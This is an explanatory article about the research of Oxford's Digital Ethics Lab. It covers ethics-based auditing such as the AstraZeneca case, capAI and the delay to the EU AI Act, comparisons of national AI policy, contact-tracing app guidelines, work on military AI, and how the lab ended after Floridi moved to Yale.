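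Morley and colleagues illustrated their approach with the ethics framework of Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that works with AI start-ups. The framework has four levels. The top level contains the five principles, and the second contains seven plainer instructions, such as "use data responsibly". The third consists of questions for the company to discuss, and the fourth gives access to practical tools, such as software that finds bias in data.

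Some meaning is lost as principles are turned into instructions and questions. Autonomy starts as the power to decide, but on the second level it becomes an instruction to communicate openly, and the sample questions cover whether the company is honest about risks and publishes its policies. The bank could answer yes to both and still give applicants no say in whether a machine assesses them.

Five of the six co-authors who wrote about the framework disclosed close ties to Digital Catapult. Floridi chaired its ethics board, three others had worked there, and it partly funded Morley's research. Mökander declared no tie. Digital Catapult was trying out a partial version of Ethics as a Service, with the framework, consultations and a board. Morley and colleagues acknowledged that whether the full model works in practice "is yet to be seen".

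### What practitioners wanted

All this work assumed that people who build AI know about its ethical problems and want to solve them. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) examined that assumption in *Operationalising AI ethics*, using a survey with 54 responses and six interviews of 20 to 60 minutes. They distributed the survey through social media and mailing lists and found some interviewees through Digital Catapult.

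Most respondents (91%) thought it very important to design AI products ethically. When asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, but only 7%, or about four people, named autonomy or solidarity. Morley and colleagues took this as a sign that practitioners understand ethics narrowly, mainly as compliance with data protection law. They may be right, and interviewees did tend to equate ethical AI with unbiased AI. But the survey question was about companies' claims, which are weak evidence of what their employees understand.

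Responsibility was unclear. About a quarter of respondents thought everyone involved should be responsible, and 13% thought the executive team should share responsibility. Fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern or that anyone would listen. Half said they would leave their jobs over serious ethical concerns. Survey respondents felt fairly comfortable raising such concerns, but the interviewees, who talked about retaliation and burnout, did not.

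The respondents wanted practical help more than further principles. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, but 28% would have found them useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which about 20% had access to and 24% considered useful. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but added, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Several preferred enforceable standards, which fits Mittelstadt's view that principles need institutions to support them.

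With a sample this small, a few answers can shift any of the percentages. People who respond to a survey on AI ethics also probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do, so the 91% is likely too high for the industry as a whole. Later research in medicine points to similar needs. In the focus groups for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, some participants had little or no formal training in ethics, and one began to take it seriously only after journal reviewers raised it. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* describes workshops in which the staff of an EU-funded project drafted measurable requirements for their own system and identified ethical issues that the HLEG's principles did not cover.

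### Ethics-based auditing

Only 6% of the survey's respondents, about three people, had used an outside ethics audit. The lab set out the theory of such audits in the same year. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that an audit can examine a person, part of an organisation or a technical system.

At the bank, a functionality audit would examine the reasons behind the system's decisions, a code audit would examine the program itself, and an impact audit would measure the effects on applicants. Mökander and colleagues recommended combining all three. They argued that most serious failures come from mistakes about what the system should do rather than errors in the code, so a technical check alone would miss them. The auditor may be a public body, a contractor or a special department of the company, but must work independently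 of the normal chain of command.

An audit of this kind tests whether an organisation follows its principles, not whether the principles are good. Mökander and colleagues conceded that auditing is not morally good in itself. They allowed organisations to write their own principles, provided these were coherent and justifiable. If nobody checks that they are, a company could choose undemanding principles and pass the audit by following them.

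### The audit at AstraZeneca

The lab's most detailed evidence on auditing comes from AstraZeneca, a drug company with over 76,000 employees. The company published principles for AI in November 2020 and later commissioned an outside firm to check how far it had put them into practice. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months. They sat in on internal and audit meetings, all online, and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research, which they disclose and discuss as a limitation in the article.

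The audit lasted 14 weeks in late 2021 and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors looked at the company's overall governance and examined selected projects in depth, through interviews and documents. They did not test any AI system or review its source code or data in detail. One participant, surprised that the questions were about assumptions and documentation, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

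AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which systems its principles covered. A narrow definition of AI might miss risks, and a broad one would add bureaucracy to statistical methods that the industry had used for years, so the company listed examples instead. The rules did not cover a routine statistical test in data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial. This approach was practical but made a full inventory of AI systems difficult, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for close examination. Such reliance can steer auditors away from a company's worst systems, even if the company does not intend it.

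AstraZeneca had difficulty with common standards because its business areas operate independently. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data for systems from outside suppliers. Mökander and Floridi warned that if a company applies stricter rules to its own systems than to those it buys, it may outsource the risky projects, a practice they compared to ethics dumping.

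Communication was also slow. The company spent over six months drawing up the principles and another year spreading them, but during the audit staff in some parts of the company still had not heard of the document that explained how to comply. To measure progress, the auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, because a checklist can turn an audit into box-ticking. Mökander and Floridi thought these discussions were the most fruitful part of the audit, although answers to open questions are harder to compare from year to year than scores.

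Even before the audit began, the prospect of it led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures. But Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure the audit's effect on the behaviour of AI systems, and they had no similar unaudited company for comparison. The case shows that a large company can carry out such an audit, roughly how much work it takes and where the difficulties lie, but not that audits make AI fairer or safer. Mökander and Floridi considered AstraZeneca highly representative of large firms with AI principles, such as Google and BMW. However, a drug company has long-established procedures for managing data, quality and safety, and a firm without them might find an audit harder.

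Outside review is still far from universal in humanitarian and development work. In *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem*, 15 of 83 survey respondents (18%) reported an independent ethics review for digital or AI projects, and 40 did not know whether there was one. These answers do not show whether such reviews improve the projects.

### capAI and the EU's AI Act

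AstraZeneca's audit was voluntary, but the European Commission's proposed AI Act would make checks on high-risk AI systems a legal duty. In response, *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) set out a 91-page procedure for checking whether a system conforms to the proposed Act. The co-authors included Taddeo, Mökander and members of Oxford's business school.

The capAI procedure follows an AI system through the key stages of its life. According to the law firm CMS's *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, it also includes a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems and an optional scorecard that shows customers how the company manages ethical issues. The Future of Life Institute describes capAI as a way to turn ethical principles into verifiable criteria, and reported at one point that firms were helping to validate it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues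 (2026) cite it in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, though this does not show that any company uses it.

The Act relies less on outside checks than Ethics as a Service did. For high-risk systems not part of products already covered by other EU law, the provider generally carries out the assessment itself, according to the Portuguese government's *Certification and Conformity Assessment*. A detailed procedure like capAI could make that self-assessment more thorough, but it cannot remove the conflict of interest that Morley and colleagues saw in internal audits. Mökander and Floridi report that the Commission estimated the cost of certifying one system at €16,800 to €23,000, about 10 to 14% of its development cost. Critics consider this estimate too low.

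The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 to postpone them, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules take effect. The standards are meant to help companies turn legal requirements into working procedures. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are in the stand-alone group, so the bank in the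 example would have until December 2027 to comply.

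## Research on government policy and defence, and the end of the lab

Besides its work with companies, the lab studied how governments planned to deal with AI and recommended changes. A journal accepted the first of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), in March 2017, two months before the lab opened. Cath, Taddeo and Floridi went on to work in the lab, and later members used the article as a baseline.

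### The American, European and British reports of 2016

Cath and colleagues compared a report by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a draft by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, and a report by the House of Commons science and technology committee. They asked what kind of society each document described, what responsibilities it gave government, industry and researchers, and where its recommendations fell short.

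| Report | Main approach | What Cath and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
| US | Let industry innovate, fit AI into existing rules, fund long-term research | Specific methods for making AI transparent, and a way to decide who may declare data unbiased |
| EU | A European agency for robotics and AI, a register of smart robots, a charter for designers | AI that has no robot body, and accountability and transparency as guiding principles |
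| UK | Light regulation, with a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute | A plan for acting on the recommendations |

They called the British commission "an excellent suggestion". All five co-authors were affiliated with the Turing Institute, which would have housed the commission, so they were not impartial.

Their main complaint was that none of the reports had an explicit long-term view of the society that AI should help to build. They proposed an independent international Council on AI and Data Ethics, which governments might set up but would not control. They also proposed human dignity as the guiding idea. They knew that many people consider dignity an empty concept, and replied that it already appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in EU law. This shows that the word has a history in law, but it does not help a government choose between, say, taxing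 automation and retraining the workers it displaces.

Some of the gaps have since closed. By 2021 the EU's policy covered AI in general, and the HLEG's requirements included accountability and transparency. In the US, the Trump administration at first wanted no national plan for AI but adopted an outline of one in February 2019. The Global Partnership on AI, which the US and EU had joined by 2020, brings several sectors together across borders, as the proposed council would have, but this does not show that anyone took the idea from Cath and colleagues.

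### China's AI strategy

The lab next studied AI policy outside the West. In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) examined the plan that China's State Council released in July 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion). Assessments of China's technical abilities quickly go out of date, so Roberts and colleagues concentrated on what the government wanted AI for. They identified three purposes: international competition (including military competition), economic growth, and "social governance", which covers both public services and citizens' behaviour.

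They considered the plan closer to a "wish list" with incentives attached, from which companies and local governments choose, and warned against reading it as a set of orders. The government picked Baidu to develop self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities and Tencent for medical imaging, but other companies still compete in those fields. They also found that social credit, often taken for a single national system, was a mix of national blacklists, separate local schemes and private ones. Some of the local trials used little more than pen and paper. They still objected to vague criteria, such as the points Fuzhou awards for being hard-working.

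The study is most useful on privacy. In May 2018 China introduced a data protection standard that defines sensitive information more broadly than the GDPR does. The standard is formally voluntary, but Baidu and Alipay had to overhaul their data policies because they had not complied with its spirit. Roberts and colleagues thought its exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests" were a bigger weakness, in a country whose courts answer to the Communist Party. People in China have some privacy protection from companies but little from the state.

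They gave the example of WeDoctor, a company that offered free check-ups to people in the countryside, linked the results to their identity numbers without asking for consent, and used the data to train software that suggests diagnoses to village doctors. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.4 in OECD countries, so the software might do a lot of good at little risk to each patient.

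Roberts and colleagues rejected this defence. They argued that if a country protects individuals too strictly, people can correct that by agreeing to share their data, but a country that puts society first has no such easy remedy. This is a good argument for asking patients first, but it is weaker where too few agree, because other patients are then worse off.

Roberts and colleagues found that China lacked a way to put ethical principles into effect, protection from government surveillance, and short-term help for workers. They cited an estimate that automation could displace 100 million manufacturing workers by 2030, but it is too early to check that figure. Revisions had closed some loopholes in the privacy standard by the time the study appeared, but they did not expect China to limit the government's own access to data soon.

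This work led to two more comparisons. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, Roberts and Cowls made recommendations to policymakers on both sides. Hine and Floridi used many documents available only in Chinese for *Artificial Intelligence with American Values and Chinese Characteristics*. They concluded that the US and China face significant obstacles to cooperation but still have room for dialogue.

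### The EU and the US in 2021

In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues returned to two of the governments in the 2017 study and were more explicit about the standard they used to judge them. Under this standard, which they called ethical pluralism, several visions of a good AI society can be valid, provided that each rests on values such as democracy, privacy and human rights. They compared these visions to the world's 15 types of domestic electrical plug, which differ in shape but share a function, so people can make adapters.

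The analogy makes the differences look easier to bridge than they are. The EU and US had an adapter for their privacy rules, a data-transfer framework called the Privacy Shield, but Roberts and colleagues themselves report that the European Court of Justice ruled its protection inadequate in July 2020.

They concluded that the EU's approach to AI at home was "ethically superior", because it put citizens' rights first while the US left most decisions to industry. The lab had a stake in this verdict, because the HLEG guidelines that Floridi helped to write count in the EU's favour in the comparison. But Roberts and colleagues also found plenty of gaps in the EU's policy:

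- It did not address the greenhouse gases emitted in training AI models.
- It protected individuals but not the privacy of groups.
- It neglected harm to society as a whole, such as the polarising effect of systems that recommend content.
- It had no developed position on military AI.
- It let most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

They also expected the benefits to be uneven, since Finland ranked 55 places above Croatia in an index of readiness for AI.

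In the US they found principles and voluntary frameworks but hardly any binding federal rules. San Francisco and Portland had restricted facial recognition, so people's protection depended on where they lived. The federal government also promised in its documents to defend "American values" but defined them inconsistently.

The AI Act was still a draft when the study appeared. Roberts and colleagues expected it to strengthen the EU's lead by providing "a robust enforcement mechanism for high-risk uses". The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so nobody can yet say how robust the enforcement is. In May 2023, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, which covered a country the 2021 study had left out.

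### Sixteen questions for contact-tracing apps

These studies mostly judged policies that governments had already written. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the lab tried to advise governments while they were still deciding. In June 2020 at least 47 contact-tracing apps were available around the world. They ran on people's phones and told them if they had spent time near someone with the virus. Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*, proposed a way to decide whether such an app was justified. They took four tests from human rights documents, including the European Convention on Human Rights:

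- Necessity: the app must help to save lives, and no better solution exists.
- Proportionality: the situation is grave enough to justify the app's possible harms.
- Scientific validity: evidence shows that the app will work, arrive in time, attract enough users and give accurate results. Bluetooth signals can mislead, for example, when a wall separates two people.
- Time limits: the app has an explicit and reasonable end date.

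The first four of the 16 questions apply these tests to determine whether an app is worth building. The other 12 concern how to build it. The app should be voluntary, ask for consent, keep data private and let users erase their data. It should have a defined purpose, cover only COVID-19 and be used only for prevention, not as a pass for returning to work. It should not be used to punish anyone. It should also be open source, be free to everyone, work on as many phones as possible and have a process for shutting it down.

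In theory an app should satisfy all 16, but Morley and colleagues expected trade-offs that would vary by country. For example, an app that needs a newer phone excludes fewer people in South Korea, where more than 95% had a smartphone in 2018, than in Japan, where 66% did. They also wanted an independent body to repeat the assessment regularly. They wrote that "if an app fails, it becomes unnecessary, and thus unethical", and gave the example of Australia's app, which had still not reached its minimum target of 40% adoption more than a month after launch.

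The questions can be applied to the NHS COVID-19 app, which launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Floridi disclosed in the guidelines that he sat on the app's data ethics advisory board. According to *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact*, the app counted an encounter as high-risk if it lasted at least fifteen minutes within two metres, and also considered how infectious the user was likely to be. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that contact tracing through the app prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million, depending on the assumptions) and 9,600 deaths in its first year. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* records users' complaints about wrong alerts and trouble with older phones.

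| Question | Evidence on the NHS app | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Is it effective, timely, popular and accurate? | About 1 million fewer cases in a year, but some wrong alerts | Effective, with doubts about accuracy |
| 7. Does it keep data private and users anonymous? | It used Apple and Google's system, which needs no central store of data, and random ID numbers | Largely yes |
| 10. Is its purpose limited? | It offered other services besides contact tracing, and these changed over time | Unclear |
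| 15. Is it equally accessible? | Older phones caused trouble, and around one-fifth of UK adults did not use a smartphone | No |

The third question is hard to answer before launch, when it matters most. The best evidence that the app worked came from a year of use, so a government that insisted on such evidence beforehand would never have launched it. In the tenth question, Morley and colleagues counted it against an app if developers could keep adding features, yet they also wanted developers to improve apps that had stopped being useful.

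Braun and Hummel (2020) objected in *Contact-tracing apps* that the answers depend on which value takes priority, and that this needs to be settled before anyone starts on the questions. Someone who cares most about individual freedom may reject an app that someone concerned with public health would accept. Morley and colleagues had already conceded that people would disagree about priorities. Their questions make such disagreements easier to locate, since two people who reach different verdicts on the NHS app can see whether they disagree about its accuracy or about how much it matters that it excludes a fifth of adults. But the guidelines contain no method for resolving the second kind of disagreement. Morley and colleagues said that their questions had already informed developments in France, Italy and the UK, but gave no details.

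### Cyber conflict and AI in defence

Taddeo mainly studied conflict between states. Her doubts about applying Cold War deterrence to cyber conflict recur in the 2017 article by Cath and colleagues. Cath and colleagues criticised the White House for relying on existing humanitarian law to govern autonomous weapons, and wanted states to agree on shared values suited to the new kind of conflict.

The lab's study of China shows how difficult that would be. In 2011 China co-sponsored a proposed code of conduct at the United Nations against using information technology for aggression, but it has also run cyber operations against American infrastructure. It has called for a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them, and its definition covers only fully autonomous systems. Roberts and colleagues thought propaganda might partly explain this, but they also took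 seriously Chinese officials' fears of an arms race, and of a conflict that escalates by mistake because states have no clear norms for using such weapons.

Taddeo and her co-authors also examined the principles that the US Defense Innovation Board issued for military AI in February 2020, which require its use to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the 2021 comparison of the EU and US, they welcomed the principles but objected to the reasoning behind them, that AI is essential for staying ahead of adversaries. A military determined to stay ahead may build weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. They saw this risk in Golden Horde, an American programme for swarming munitions.

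A defender of the principles could reply that they already forbid a weapon nobody can control, whatever the motive for building it, because such a weapon is not "governable". The wording supports this reply, but the objection still has force if the people who decide whether a weapon is governable are also under pressure to field it first.

Taddeo has sat on the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory panel since 2021 and wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). Her university profile, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, describes the book as the first systematic philosophical treatment of the subject. A research project of the same name examined why ethical rules for military AI are hard to establish. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, the barriers include rivalry between states,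 fragmented international regulation, and public narratives that put military superiority before ethics. A second phase looked for obstacles inside organisations.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, paid for the project. This raises the same question as Google's grants to the OII, because the funder belongs to the sector under study. However, a defence ministry would not obviously welcome the finding about military superiority.

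### Floridi's move and the end of the lab

In January 2023 Floridi accepted an offer from Yale University to become founding director of its Digital Ethics Center and a professor in its cognitive science programme, according to *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (2023). His Oxford college, Exeter, announced on 26 June that he would start that autumn (*Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University*, 2023).

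There is no reliable date for the lab's closure. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) lists Floridi's directorship as running from May 2017 to June 2021 and his professorship as ending in July 2023, but Exeter College still described him as the lab's director in June 2023. The 2021 date may be an error, or he may have given up the formal post while people went on using the title. The OII does not appear to have published a statement closing the lab.

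Taddeo stayed in Oxford. In September 2023 the university gave her the title of Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Leading digital ethics expert awarded Full Professor status* (2023). She now leads a research group at the institute with almost the same name as her title.

### The groups at Yale and Oxford

The Yale center took over the lab's general mission and some of its wording, with both promising to mitigate the "risks and shortcomings" of digital innovation. Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* described a small operation in its first year, with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants. They were studying the ethics and law of chips that connect to the brain, and national control of digital infrastructure. Floridi compared himself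 to a town dentist, "telling people to floss and brush before it's too late". He later invited applications for several research posts, due by 1 March 2026, in *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*.

Taddeo's group has a narrower focus. The Oxford Internet Institute lists autonomous weapons, cyber conflict, surveillance and neurotechnologies among the group's subjects. In June 2026 Taddeo commented in New Scientist on a reported Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. She still works with Floridi, and their co-edited book, *A Companion to Digital Ethics*, came out in 2025.

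Roberts, who led the studies of China and of the EU and US, is a doctoral student in Taddeo's group and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. Where other members went is less clear. The online record of Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020), *Ethical Guidelines for SARS-CoV-2 Digital Tracking and Tracing Systems*, an early version of the contact-tracing guidelines, lists Floridi at Yale, Morley at Oxford's Bennett Institute of Applied Data Science and Cowls still at the OII, but such entries are often out of date.

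Work on cyber conflict, defence and general digital ethics has clearly continued. The Yale project on national control of infrastructure also takes up a theme of the 2021 comparison, which discussed the EU's wish for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies. Neither the Oxford group's list of subjects nor the early account of the Yale center mentions ethics-based auditing, digital health or the data of the dead. Those descriptions are too short to show that work on these three subjects stopped, but none of the three obviously fits in either group.
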